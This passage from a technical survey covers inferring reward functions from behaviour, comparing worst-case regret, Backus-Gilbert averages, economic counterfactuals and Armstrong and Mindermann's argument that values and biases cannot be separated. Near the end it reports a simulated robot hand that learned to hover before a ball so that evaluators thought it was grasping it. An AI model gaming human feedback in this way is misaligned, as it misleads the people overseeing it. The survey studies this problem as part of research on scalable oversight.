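The feasible set usually has infinitely many members, so no program can list them all. Lazzati and colleagues therefore call it "a mere theoretical tool." Their algorithm checks one proposed reward function at a time and accepts it if its score is below a threshold. If the estimated scores are accurate to within 0.01, a threshold of 0.06 accepts every reward function with a true score of 0.05 or less, but also some with true scores up to 0.07. A threshold of 0.04 accepts none with a true score above 0.05 but rejects some that should pass.

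A reward function with a low score may still be wrong about everything except the observed choice. Swapping the values of cake and soup in the first example leaves the score at 0.01. The score also depends on the scale of the rewards. Dividing the bad explanation by 100, so that cake is worth 0.01 and the other two are worth 0, also gives a score of 0.01. A threshold therefore means little unless the candidates share a scale.

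### Choosing against the worst case

Lazzati and Metelli treat every piece of feedback as a constraint on the true reward function. A constraint might be that a demonstration is optimal, that one course of events is no better than another or, more unusually, that one step is worth 80% of a whole course of events. The feasible set contains the reward functions that satisfy all the constraints. Without probabilities, the set has no average, so someone who has to act on it needs another rule.

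They describe the application by the options available and a loss L(r, x), which is how much someone loses by choosing option x if r is the true reward function. For planning, the loss is the regret. For estimating how strongly a person prefers one policy to another, it is the size of the error in the estimate. They then choose the option whose worst loss over the feasible set is smallest. The loss that remains is

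I = min over x of [ max over feasible r of L(r, x) ]

They call I the uninformativeness of the feedback for that application. The same feedback can be uninformative for one application and sufficient for another.

Suppose only two reward functions fit, R1 and R2, and there are three policies to choose from.

| Policy | Score if R1 is true | Score if R2 is true | Worst regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
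| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 4 |

An observer who settles on R1 chooses policy 1 and has a regret of 10 if R2 is true. Settling on R2 carries the same risk. Policy 3 is not the best under either reward function, but its regret is at most 4. Tossing a coin between the first two policies gives an expected score of 5 and an expected regret of 5, so policy 3 is still better. The uninformativeness is 4, so anyone who needs a guarantee of 3 or less must collect more feedback.

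A Bayesian who thinks R1 and R2 equally likely would also choose policy 3, because its average score is 6 and the others average 5. The two approaches disagree once the Bayesian gives one candidate a probability above 60%. At 70% for R1, policy 1 averages 7, and the Bayesian accepts the risk of losing 10. The 70% is a good reason to take that risk if it reflects real knowledge about people, but a poor one if it only reflects a convenient choice of prior.

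The framework also gives a more useful answer than Skalse and colleagues' test, which treats ambiguity as harmless if all the candidates lead to the same choice. Suppose three actions are worth 1, 0 and 0 under one candidate and 0.95, 1 and 0 under the other. The candidates disagree about the best action, but the first action is at most 0.05 worse than the best one under either candidate.

### A useful reward function that nobody holds

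Sometimes a planning program needs a reward function as input. In the table, neither R1 nor R2 would make the program choose policy 3, so the observer would have to supply a different one. The average of R1 and R2 would work, because it gives the three policies scores of 5, 5 and 6.

Lazzati and Metelli show that averaging isn't always enough. In their example, the first action is worth 1 under one candidate and 0 under the other, the second has these values reversed, and the third is worth 0.5 under both. No weighted average of the candidates ranks the third action above both others. A reward function that ranks it first limits the regret to 0.5, but it lies outside the feasible set even if the set includes all the averages. As far as they know, no earlier work on reward learning had looked for a reward function outside the set.

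The same thing can happen when estimating the rewards themselves. Suppose the feasible set for the rewards of three states consists of (1, 1, 1), (−1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1), (1, 1, −1) and all their weighted averages. The estimate (0, 0, 0) is off by at most 1 for each state, but it is not in the set, because the three rewards of every member add up to at least 1. Any estimate in the set has a worst-case error of at least 1.33.

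A reward function from outside the set is a tool for limiting losses. If the model of the person is correct, it can't be what the person wants, so it would be a mistake to publish it as a description of the person's values, and any report that includes it has to include the set as well.

The benefit of choosing this way depends on the loss. If the loss behaves like an ordinary distance between reward functions, this method can at most halve the worst-case error of an arbitrary choice from the feasible set. For planning, the improvement can be much larger. When the observed behaviour is assumed to be optimal, the feasible set includes the zero reward, and a planner given that reward might do anything. Repeating the observed behaviour in the same environment, however, has no regret under any reward in the set.

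### The Rob-ReL experiment

Lazzati and Metelli built an algorithm, Rob-ReL, for estimating how strongly a person prefers one policy to another. It searches the feasible set for the reward functions that give the smallest and largest differences in expected return between the two policies. At each step it adjusts the rewards and increases the penalties for any constraints they violate. The best estimate is the midpoint between the two differences, and the uninformativeness is half the distance between them.

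The test used a simulated person called Alice, who travels along a three-lane road for five steps. Balls are worth 0.7 to her, squares 0.1, triangles 0.2 and empty spaces nothing. The algorithm had to estimate how much she prefers always steering right to always steering left, and the correct answer was 0.39. It was not given the three values, only one demonstration, two comparisons of policies and three comparisons of individual trips, all consistent with those values.

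After 1,200 rounds, the smallest possible difference was −0.62 and the largest was 1.02. Rob-ReL therefore reported 0.2, with an error of at most 0.82. The actual error was 0.19. An observer who picked an arbitrary reward function from the feasible set could have been wrong by as much as 1.64.

The range includes zero, so six pieces of feedback had not settled whether Alice prefers right or left. Reporting a single number like 0.2 would have hidden this. But the experiment was only an illustration, with three unknown values, error-free feedback, and exact knowledge of the policies and the road. The general guarantee for Rob-ReL covers estimates from limited data, but it requires some reward function to satisfy every constraint by a margin. It doesn't apply if demonstrations are assumed to be exactly optimal, so the observer has to allow for at least a small shortfall in each.

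### Absurd candidates

Critics of worst-case rules object that the worst case is often ridiculous. For the person who orders juice 73% of the time, d + e = 1. Suppose wine no longer causes hangovers, so that only d matters. If there is no limit on the rewards, d could be a million or minus a million. Both drinks then have unlimited worst-case regret, so the rule can't be used to choose between them.

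A hard bound fixes this. If d and e must both lie between −2 and 2, then d is between −1 and 2. Serving juice risks a regret of 1 and serving wine risks 2, so the rule chooses juice. But the regret of 2 comes from a candidate with e = −1, which describes someone who would rather have a hangover than not. If we exclude such candidates, d is at most 1 and the two drinks are equally risky, so the rule chose juice only because the set included an absurd candidate.

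Defenders of the rule can reply that the observer should have ruled this candidate out. "Nobody prefers a hangover" is a constraint like any other, and stating it lets others dispute it. The calculation also makes the problem easy to find, because it identifies the reward function that causes the worst loss. In Alice's case, the observer could ask her a question that would rule out at least one of the two extreme reward functions.

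Some absurd candidates have no effect. Someone indifferent to everything would have no regret under any policy, so adding that candidate to the table of three policies changes nothing. The dangerous candidates are those with extreme stakes. If a third reward function gives policy 3 a score of −100 and the others 0, policy 3 now risks a regret of 100. The best remaining choice is close to a coin toss between policies 1 and 2, with an expected regret of about 5. A Bayesian could give the third reward function a probability of one in a million and keep policy 3. With a set, the observer must count a candidate fully or not at all, which is a disadvantage when they have good reason to think it unlikely but can't exclude it.

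Leaving out probabilities doesn't avoid the problem of scale either. If we multiply every reward in R1 by 10, it still describes the same preferences, but policy 3 could now have a regret of 40, while policy 1's regret is still at most 10, so the rule switches to policy 1. Lazzati and Metelli limit every reward to between 0 and 1, which prevents extreme stakes but doesn't give all the candidates the same scale. When β is unknown, the observer can't infer the scale from choices and has to assume one, much as a Bayesian has to choose a prior.

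If the worst loss is still too large, Lazzati and Metelli recommend collecting more feedback. When that is impossible, the observer can accept a weaker guarantee or make a stronger assumption about the person, for instance that a driver is optimal rather than nearly optimal. A stronger assumption shrinks the set and lowers the calculated loss, but also makes the true reward function more likely to be outside the set. The calculation doesn't include the loss in that case.

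## The case for reporting only what every candidate agrees on

An observer whose feasible set is too wide can either strengthen the assumptions or try to infer less from the data. George Backus and Freeman Gilbert developed the second option for geophysics in the late 1960s. They looked for quantities that have the same value in every model of the Earth that fits the data, and gave up on recovering a complete model.

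### Averages that the data determine

Kaplunov, Hofstede and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic multiparameter Backus–Gilbert method*, explain the theory for a property m that varies with depth z, such as density. It applies when each measurement adds up the property over all depths, with some depths counting more than others:

d_i = ∫ G_i(z) · m(z) dz

G_i(z) is how strongly measurement i responds to depth z. Now multiply each measurement by a number a_i and add the results:

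Σ a_i · d_i = ∫ A(z) · m(z) dz, where A(z) = Σ a_i · G_i(z)

The combination is another weighted sum of m, and it is an average if the weights A(z) add up to 1. The left side contains only measurements and the analyst's chosen numbers, so its value is the same for every model that fits the data exactly, even if those models differ elsewhere.

Dividing the toy equation m1 + 2·m2 = 2 by 3 gives a weighted average, one third of m1 plus two thirds of m2, that equals exactly 2/3. The equation doesn't determine m1 alone, because that would require weights of 1 and 0, and no multiple of (1, 2) equals (1, 0).

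With many measurements, the analyst can tune the numbers a_i until the average describes a region of interest. Kaplunov and colleagues measure how far the weights spread from a target depth z₀ by

s = 12 · ∫ (z − z₀)² · A(z)² dz

and choose the a_i that make s as small as possible while the weights still add up to 1. The factor of 12 makes s easy to read. If the average counts every depth equally within a band centred on z₀, s is the width of that band.

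The choice of s is partly a matter of taste, as Kaplunov and colleagues admit, so this method involves a preference, as regularization does. But here the preference only determines which average to report. Two analysts who measure spread differently will report different averages that can both be right, whereas if they regularize differently and report different values for m1, at least one of them is wrong.

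### Sharper averages are noisier

Suppose the ground has three layers, and two instruments each measure a different weighted average of their densities. The first gives the top, middle and bottom layers weights of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the second gives them 40%, 30% and 30%. Each reading has a random error of about 0.1. An analyst who cares about the top layer could combine the readings in several ways.

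| Multipliers for the two readings | Weights on top, middle and bottom | Error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 45%, 30%, 25% | 0.07 |
| 2 and −1 | 60%, 30%, 10% | 0.22 |
| 3 and −2 | 70%, 30%, 0% | 0.36 |

The last row removes the bottom layer completely, but its error is five times that of the first row, because subtracting one reading from another cancels what they have in common but not their errors. Kaplunov and colleagues handle this by adding a penalty for the error's variance to s, and the analyst decides how much blur to accept in return for lower variance. Better instruments would reduce the errors in all three rows, but the middle layer would still have 30% of the weight in every average because both instruments weight it equally.

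Kaplunov and colleagues applied their version to firn, the compacted old snow on top of the Greenland ice sheet, using surface waves recorded along a fibre-optic cable. The waves depend on two seismic wave speeds as well as on density, so any average of the density is also partly affected by those speeds. They added a penalty for this contamination too. With it, the data constrained the density directly to a depth of about ten metres. Noise prevented direct constraints any deeper.

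Valentine and Sambridge credit the theory with an "inherent honesty", but they also explain why few geophysicists use it. Each result is an average with its own weights, which the reader has to keep in mind when interpreting it. The theory is designed for strictly linear problems, although a variant exists for mildly nonlinear ones. Most importantly, a set of averages usually can't be used for further simulation, because a program that simulates earthquake waves needs a value at every depth. Similarly, a planning program needs a reward for every step.

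### The ring around a black hole

A looser version of the idea is to solve the problem in many different ways and trust what the solutions share. Astronomers did this for the first image of a black hole, M87*, which the Event Horizon Telescope collaboration published in April 2019. The telescope is a network of radio dishes around the world, and each pair measures one component of the image, roughly how strongly it resembles stripes of a certain width and direction. The network had few pairs, so infinitely many images fit the data.

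*First M87 Event Horizon Telescope Results. IV* (2019) describes how four teams worked on the data for seven weeks without seeing each other's results. Two mainly used CLEAN, a traditional method that builds an image out of bright points, and two used regularization. All four found a ring about 40 microarcseconds across that was brighter on its southern side.

The astronomers then ran three software packages with almost 50,000 combinations of settings. They tested each combination on simulated data from known shapes, including a disc with no hole and a pair of blobs, to see whether it would produce a false ring. About 1,900 combinations passed and also fitted the real data. Their images agreed on the dark centre, the diameter of the ring and the brighter south, but not on the ring's width or finer structure.

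This agreement is weaker than in Backus-Gilbert theory, where a short proof covers every model that fits. Here, the comparison covers only 1,900 of the infinitely many images that fit, and an assumption common to all the methods could produce the same feature in every image. Miyoshi, Kato and Makino made an objection of this kind in *The Jet and Resolved Features of the Central Supermassive Black Hole of M87* (2022). They reanalysed the public data with a much wider field of view and found a bright core with knots and a jet instead of a ring. They attributed the ring to the narrow field of view and to gaps in the telescope's coverage.

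The collaboration rejected their analysis as flawed, and several other groups recovered the ring from the same data with their own methods. The ring's width depends more on the method. In *The Image of the M87 Black Hole Reconstructed with PRIMO* (2023), Medeiros and colleagues used patterns learned from simulated black holes and got a ring about half as wide. The best evidence for the ring is probably a second set of observations, from 2018, because an additional telescope in Greenland changed the gaps in coverage. The collaboration's images from those observations, published in 2024, show a ring of the same size, with its brightest part about 30 degrees further round.

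### How much ambiguity an application tolerates

The juice and wine example has the same form as the toy equation. The observer knows only that d + e = 1, where d is the immediate advantage of juice and e is the advantage per step of avoiding a hangover. This is enough to predict the person's next choice in the same situation. But it isn't enough to find d, because no multiple of (1, 1) equals (1, 0). If wine stopped causing hangovers, the choice would depend only on d.

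Observing the person at a second discount rate can supply the missing combination, with the same trade-off as for the three layers. With rates of 0.5 and 0.9, the multipliers that isolate d are 1.125 and −0.125, which add hardly any error. With rates of 0.5 and 0.51, they are about 25.5 and −24.5, and the error in d is about 35 times the error in each gap, so the estimate may be too noisy to use even though d can be isolated in principle.

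Skalse and colleagues give a general test that doesn't require the problem to be linear. They treat a data source as a function f, where f(R) is everything that unlimited data would reveal if R were the true reward function. An application is another function g, where g(R) is what the user wants to compute, such as the set of optimal policies. The application tolerates the ambiguity of the data if, for all reward functions R1 and R2,

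f(R1) = f(R2) implies g(R1) = g(R2)

Reward functions that the observer can't tell apart using the data must differ only in ways that don't matter for the user's application. The observer can then pick any reward function that fits, and g will give the right answer.

The test also ranks data sources. If one source reveals everything that another does, the first suffices for at least as many applications. Information lost at one stage can't be recovered later, so if a person's exact Q values wouldn't settle a question, neither would anything computed from them, including the person's optimal and Boltzmann behaviour.

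Some changes to a reward function don't affect a given kind of evidence, and these changes therefore determine what that evidence can be used for. The table applies the theorems of Skalse and colleagues to three planning tasks, assuming a correct model of the person, the same starting states and the same discount rate. "No" means the evidence isn't always sufficient.

| Evidence | Same environment | Same possible steps, different odds | New steps become possible |
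| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recorded optimal behaviour | yes, if the person sometimes takes each optimal action | no | no |
| Recorded Boltzmann behaviour | yes | no | no |
| Boltzmann comparisons of whole courses of events | yes | yes | no |
| Boltzmann comparisons of fragments | yes | yes | no |
| Comparisons of lotteries over whole courses | yes | yes | no |
| Error-free comparisons of whole courses | only if nothing is left to chance | no | no |

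Almost any of these sources is enough for planning in the same environment. Error-free comparisons are the exception because they give only a ranking, which isn't enough for a planner that has to choose between gambles.

If someone never orders wine, the condition in the first row rules out the reward that is zero everywhere. Under that reward, wine would also be optimal, so the person would sometimes order it.

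If the candidates agree on the best policy, that guarantees only that the best policy is right. Suppose three policies are worth 10, 9 and 0 under one candidate and 10, 0 and 9 under another. Both rank the first policy highest, but a learning algorithm that fails to find it and settles for one candidate's second choice gets 0 if the other candidate is correct. Skalse and colleagues point out that real algorithms often fail to find the best policy, so it may be prudent to require agreement on the whole ranking of policies.

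Behaviour fails in the second column because it reveals only average rewards, which change with the odds. Comparisons do better because they show how the person values each course of events separately, whatever its probability. No source passes in the third column, since nobody has chosen or judged a step that couldn't happen. This test is strict because it lets the new step have any reward. If an observer assumes, for example, that the reward depends only on where the person ends up, new steps to familiar destinations are less of a problem.

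### Predictions that survive unknown payoffs

Economists ask the same question about what they call counterfactuals, predictions of how people would behave after some change. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, derive a test that covers almost any such change. Dynamic discrete choice models are the economists' counterpart to IRL, and here too observed choices leave one unknown number per state. Kalouptsidi and colleagues let these numbers be the rewards r_J of some reference action J. The rewards of any other action a are then

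r_a = A_a · r_J + b_a, with A_a = (I − γ·P_a) · (I − γ·P_J)⁻¹

P_a is the table of transition probabilities for action a, I is the identity matrix, and b_a can be calculated from the observed choices. The prediction is settled if it is the same for every r_J.

For a change that turns each r_a into H_a · r_a plus a known amount, this happens exactly when

H_a · A_a = Ã_a · H_J

where Ã_a is A_a calculated with the new transition probabilities. The condition contains no rewards, so a researcher can check it before estimating any.

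A fixed tax or subsidy always passes, because it leaves both H and A unchanged. In the juice example, a tax worth 0.5 on juice lowers the gap from 1 to 0.5, so the share of juice orders falls from 73% to 62% under every candidate. A proportional change usually fails. If something halves d, the gap becomes 0.5 for a person with d = 1 and e = 0, but 1.5 for a person with d = −1 and e = 2. The share of juice orders would fall to 62% for the first person and rise to 82% for the second, so the observer can't predict the direction of the change.

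The candidates also agree on how people would respond if an option were removed, as long as the transition probabilities for the remaining options stay the same. They generally don't agree on the response to a new option, unless it is in effect a mixture of existing ones. Nor do they agree when a change affects where actions lead, except in special cases, which is consistent with the results for rewards. Welfare is harder still to predict, because knowing how people would respond to a change doesn't always determine how much better or worse off it would make them. For a fixed tax or subsidy, the candidates agree on the welfare effect too.

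Kalouptsidi and colleagues show how much this matters using a model of American farmland, in which owners decide each year whether to plant crops. An earlier study by Paul Scott had set some of the costs of switching between land uses to zero because there was little evidence about them. Kalouptsidi and colleagues estimated those costs from land resale prices instead, and the data rejected the zeros. Both versions of the model predict the same long-run response of land use to crop returns, which is a settled quantity. The response to a change resembling a fertilizer tax isn't settled, and the two versions predict different responses, some in opposite directions.

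A simulated market with firms entering and leaving shows how such errors arise. If a researcher wrongly assumes that firms have no fixed costs, staying in business looks very profitable, so the estimated entry costs must be high to explain why more firms don't enter, and the estimated scrap values must be high to explain why any leave. The model fits the observed choices perfectly. But because its entry costs are too high, it greatly overstates a subsidy that pays a percentage of them, and predicts that firms will enter and leave repeatedly to collect it.

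Extra assumptions can settle more predictions. Many economic models split payoffs into a part that varies with market conditions, such as profits, and a part that doesn't, such as entry costs. If market conditions vary enough, the data can determine how payoffs respond to them, even though the entry costs remain unknown. That settles how firms would behave if demand were more volatile, provided the assumed form of the payoffs is correct.

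Observing people in several environments can have a similar effect. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Rolland and colleagues that if the environments differ enough, the observations can guarantee correct predictions in a new one, even if they don't fully determine the reward.

A quantity that every candidate agrees on still has to be estimated when data is limited. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) derives estimators for quantities that depend smoothly on the reward, such as the value of a policy, and limits on how precise any estimator of them can be.

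### When too little survives

The obvious objection is that unanimity is a very demanding standard. Once wine stops causing hangovers, the candidates disagree about which drink is better, so an agent that acts only on what they all agree on couldn't serve either drink.

A small change in an assumption can also end unanimity. Suppose the observer is confident that e lies between 0 and 0.9. Then d is at least 0.1, and every candidate favours juice. If the observer raises the upper limit to 1.1, d can be as low as −0.1 and the candidates no longer all agree, although those that favour wine do so only slightly. A report of agreed conclusions would change from "juice is better" to no conclusion about which is better.

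Reporting a range reduces this problem. *Partial Identification and Inference for Dynamic Models and Counterfactuals*, by Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, shows that when the quantity of interest is a single number, the values consistent with the evidence form an interval, and gives a way to calculate its ends. With the limit at 1.1, the observer could report that the person would order juice between 48% and 73% of the time. The worst-case loss that Lazzati and Metelli calculate can similarly help with decisions. The loss from serving juice would be at most 0.1, which most hosts would accept.

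Defenders of this approach argue that the lack of agreement is worth knowing even when the range is too wide to be useful. Any definite answer would then come from the prior or the regularizer, and a reader who sees only the answer can't tell where it came from. The farmland study supports them. A policymaker who used the original model for a fertilizer tax would have relied on zeros that nobody had measured, and land prices turned out to contain the missing evidence. In the wine example, the observer knows that the missing number is d, so they can ask the person which drink they would choose if neither had after-effects.

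The reply is convincing for a researcher writing a report, or for a developer who can collect more data before building anything. It is less useful to an agent in the middle of a task, because serving no drink is also a choice, and some candidates may rate it worse than serving either juice or wine.

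## The objection that behaviour cannot separate values from mistakes

The candidate reward functions can all agree on a wrong conclusion, because the observer derives them from the same model of the person. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, then loses sleep over it and misses the deadline anyway. People tend to underestimate how long tasks take, so the student probably just wanted to finish on time. But an observer who assumes that the student chose well has to conclude that they like losing sleep and missing deadlines. Another observer might assume that the student overvalues immediate rewards and conclude that they enjoy writing through the night, and a machine acting on that conclusion might delete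 the draft so that the student could write it again.

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argue that the observer cannot infer both the student's values and biases from behaviour without further assumptions.

### Planners and rewards

Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the reward function and p is a planner, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skills, biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the policy π, and a pair fits if p(R) = π.

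In one of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house. Bob would need four tens to beat her, which is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she is probably ahead. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that he is ahead. The two explanations give her exactly opposite reward functions.

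Watching Alice play other hands would not settle the question. Mindermann and Armstrong prove that even knowing what a person would do in every possible situation is not enough. For any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner that produces π from R. The proof is trivial, since one such planner ignores the reward function and always outputs π.

Suppose someone turns off the alarm every morning, oversleeps, and then eats breakfast. All five of these explanations fit perfectly:

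| Planner | What the person wants | What a machine serving that reward would do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gives in to the comfort of bed, otherwise sensible | To get up on time and eat breakfast | Wake them and make breakfast |
| Always takes the action with the highest immediate reward | To oversleep and eat breakfast | Silence the alarm and make breakfast |
| Always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | To get up on time and skip breakfast | Wake them and hide the food |
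| Acts this way whatever the rewards are | Nothing | Anything |
| The first planner, but with every reward's sign reversed | To oversleep and skip breakfast | Silence the alarm and hide the food |

The first explanation is the one most people would give. Mindermann and Armstrong call the next three degenerate. The perfect optimizer in the second row has a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else. The perfect anti-optimizer in the third row has the negative of that reward. The indifferent planner in the fourth row has a reward of zero everywhere.

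The paper also shows how badly a machine could do if it had to act with no other information. Suppose it must choose between two actions whose rewards lie between −1 and 1. If it takes the first with probability q, its expected regret is 2·(1 − q) when the first action is worth 1 and the second −1, and 2·q when the values are reversed. Whatever q is, at least one of these is 1 or more, which is half of the largest possible regret. A machine that doesn't randomize risks the full 2. Mindermann and Armstrong cite a more general theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which says that in any such decision problem, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half of the largest possible regret.

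If any planner is allowed, the feasible set contains every reward function, so its members agree on nothing about the person's values. A Bayesian fares no better, because the likelihood of the behaviour is

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) · P(p)

where the sum runs over planners, and behaviour alone doesn't supply the prior P(p). As with enjoyment of exercise and fear of lifts, more data can't separate explanations that predict the same behaviour. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares such explanations to general relativity and a rival theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as relativity predicts. Physicists can use either theory to make predictions, so it hardly matters which is true. But a machine that maximizes the wrong reward function may do something very different from one that maximizes the right one.

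Machines can also change the behaviour they observe. Someone who sees a manipulative advert may buy the product, and a system that assumes people are rational will infer that they like it. An appendix to the 2017 preprint *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* uses planners to describe the alternative, in which the advert leaves the person's reward function unchanged but puts them in a situation where they act badly by the standard of that function. Both descriptions fit what the person does with and without the advert.

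### Why simplicity doesn't help

When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simpler ones. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the thing in question.

For any pair that fits, running the planner on the reward function produces the person's behaviour. The shortest pair therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. Each of the degenerate pairs adds only a few lines to that program, so they are always among the simplest that fit. If the behaviour took a billion bits to describe, a degenerate pair might take a few hundred more. The last row of the table is also about as simple as the first, because it differs only by two minus signs.

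Mindermann and Armstrong also argue that the reasonable pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify which parts of the behaviour are mistakes and how large they are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable planner would have to include the exact size of this effect and the reason it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People's judgements of what is rational also vary between cultures and individuals, and with the order of the questions. Mindermann and Armstrong make this part of the argument informally and call its conclusion a conjecture.

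Other measures of complexity have similar problems. The preprint's appendix considers measures that also count running time, and sketches a proof that the degenerate pairs still score well if planners can read the program that computes the rewards. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function doesn't help, because one half of each degenerate pair is trivial. Requiring the two halves to be about equally complex excludes all three degenerate pairs but not mixtures of them, such as one that treats a person as indifferent in some situations and as a perfect optimizer in the rest.

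### Replies to the argument

Rohin Shah, who introduced Armstrong's post on this result in a series on value learning, notes that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and doesn't clearly extend to every kind of regularization, though he still finds it suggestive. The conjecture is also open to doubt. If the brain contains something like goals and something like a planner, the shortest program for a person's behaviour might use both, which could make the reasonable pair the simplest. Even a few bits could matter, because the usual simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit. Ten extra bits make it about a thousand times less likely. But differences this small depend on the programming language, and nobody has a principled way to choose one, so it would be reckless to rely on two minus signs to distinguish what a person wants from its opposite.

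A more practical objection is that people work out what others want all the time. *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning* answers that they can do so because they already share assumptions about what people want and how they make mistakes, which evolution has made similar in everyone. Programmers can therefore often use their own assumptions, but they may not notice that they are doing so. For example, a company that wants to remove clickbait has to identify posts that people click on but don't really want to see. Its programmers choose the first examples, label the doubtful cases and decide which of the trained network's outputs are errors. Each step adds their own view of what users want, though they may think of it as debugging.

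A few labelled examples might be enough to rule out the absurd explanations. In the discussion below Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, a reader describes picking up a knife and making a sandwich instead of stabbing themselves. Knowing that the sandwich was the better choice rules out the anti-optimizer's reward function, which favours the stabbing, and the one that is indifferent between the two. The reader suggests collecting many such examples, labelled good or bad, and fitting a planner and a reward function to them with a penalty for complexity.

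Armstrong replies that any particular reward function is easy to reject, but that many wrong ones would remain, a lot of them simpler than the right one. By the time the programmers had given enough examples to exclude them all, they would in effect have written the reward function by hand. The reader counters that each test excludes a large group of harmful reward functions. The two never settle how many examples would be enough, and the theorem doesn't give a number. Armstrong doesn't want to abandon IRL, and has been trying to write down the assumptions it needs.

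These assumptions may not need to be long. *Normative assumptions need not be complex* describes a short program that searches an agent's code for one component that assigns numbers to histories and another that uses those numbers to choose actions. If it finds both, it reports the first as the agent's reward function, however complex that function is. It would find nothing in a human brain, which isn't laid out this way, so a version for people would need assumptions about how brains work. Any such assumption still determines which values the observer finds, because a program that looked for a different component would report different values.

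Shah and colleagues tested whether an observer could learn how a person plans with fairly modest assumptions. They assumed that a person plans the same way in similar environments. This alone can't separate a person who maximizes a reward from one who minimizes its opposite, so they tried two additions. In one version, the observer knew the true rewards for some tasks. It trained a neural network to imitate the person's planning on those tasks, then used the network to infer rewards for the others. In the other version, the observer assumed the person was close to optimal. They tested both versions on simulated people who moved around a grid and had biases such as shortsightedness, overconfidence or a weakness for nearby rewards.

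Learning the planner sometimes worked better than assuming the wrong bias. But the neural network was a less accurate planner than an exact algorithm, and the resulting loss was far larger than the gain from learning the bias, even when the observer knew some of the rewards. Networks have improved a great deal since 2019, so their inaccuracy may no longer be the main obstacle. But even a better network wouldn't remove the need for known rewards or near-optimal behaviour.

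### Human models that are nearly right

Skalse and Abate assume that every model of human behaviour will be somewhat wrong. They ask how wrong a model can be before the observer draws false conclusions about the reward, and find that the answer depends on the model.

If the observer assumes that a person behaves optimally, any mistake the person makes looks like a preference. Someone who oversleeps, for example, seems to prefer getting up late.

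The Boltzmann rule tolerates more error. The inferred reward function leads to the right policy in the same environment if the person's most common action in every state is the best one. Suppose three actions are worth 2, 1 and 0. The rule with β = 1 predicts that the person takes them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. If the person actually takes them 50%, 10% and 40% of the time, the observer will rank the second and third actions wrongly but will still identify the best one. The condition fails for someone who oversleeps every morning, because the mistake is then the most common action. Meeting the condition also doesn't ensure that the observer ranks all policies correctly. For that, the observer can be wrong only about β.

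*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a close variant of the Boltzmann rule, where a wrong β only rescales the inferred rewards. The paper also considers an expert who is slightly mistaken about the objective, so that their behaviour fits a reward function near the true one. The learned reward then does about as well in new environments as the expert would.

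Errors about the discount rate are more dangerous. If the discount rate is 0.5, the person who orders juice 73% of the time has d + e = 1, where d is the immediate advantage of juice over wine and e is the advantage per step of avoiding a hangover. An observer who assumes this rate will accept d = 2 and e = −1. But if the true rate is 0.9, the later steps count for 9 instead of 1, and these values make wine better by 7. Skalse and Abate prove that the standard models are generally not robust to any error in the discount rate or in the transition probabilities. A small error may do damage only when the rewards are extreme. If the true rate is 0.51 instead of 0.5, a candidate that the observer accepts makes wine better only if e is below about −24.5.

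They also show that a small error in the predicted behaviour doesn't guarantee a small error in the reward. With β = 1, someone who prefers tea to coffee by 0.01 chooses tea 50.25% of the time, and someone with the opposite preference chooses it 49.75% of the time. A model that is off by half a percentage point can therefore reverse the inferred preference. The reversal hardly matters if the person is nearly indifferent, but it does matter if β is actually much lower and the preference is strong.

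A bias can also help an observer infer rewards if the observer knows about it. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), two rewards lie near a hole. A rational person walks away regardless of which reward is larger, so their behaviour doesn't reveal which one is. An optimist takes the risk and goes for the larger one, which reveals their preference.

### Evaluators who are misled or still learning

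When people judge an AI system's behaviour, they can also be wrong about what the system did. In an early experiment, a simulated robot hand learned to hover in front of a ball, because the evaluators watching on video sometimes thought it was holding the ball. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose crediting the feedback to what the evaluator believed. They assume the evaluator scores an observation o as

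score(o) = Σ (how strongly the evaluator believes feature ω is present in o) · (value of ω)

where the sum runs over features such as "the ball is in the hand". If the evaluator is fully convinced by the hovering hand and gives it 10 points, then holding the ball is worth 10. An observer who ignores the evaluator's beliefs would give those 10 points to hovering.

Even an observer who knows the evaluator's beliefs exactly may not be able to recover the value of every feature. If the evaluator always assumes that a hand holding the ball will also lift it, the observer can learn only the combined value of holding and lifting from the scores. Lang and Forré prove that this ambiguity disappears if the evaluator's beliefs vary enough to cover every combination of features that can occur.

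Nobody knows an evaluator's beliefs exactly, or even the full list of features the evaluator considers. Lang and Forré prove that a broader model of those beliefs can replace the true one if it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true one allows and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building such a model from the internal features of a large AI model, but haven't tested this.

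People may also still be learning what they like. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider someone trying different kinds of film while a recommendation system observes the choices. They first assume only that the person is a no-regret learner, meaning that their average loss compared with always choosing the best option shrinks towards zero. The system can then do well by predicting that the person's last choice is the best option. If the person's total loss after T choices is at most √T, the system's total loss is at most 1 + √T, or about 0.01 per choice after 10,000 choices.

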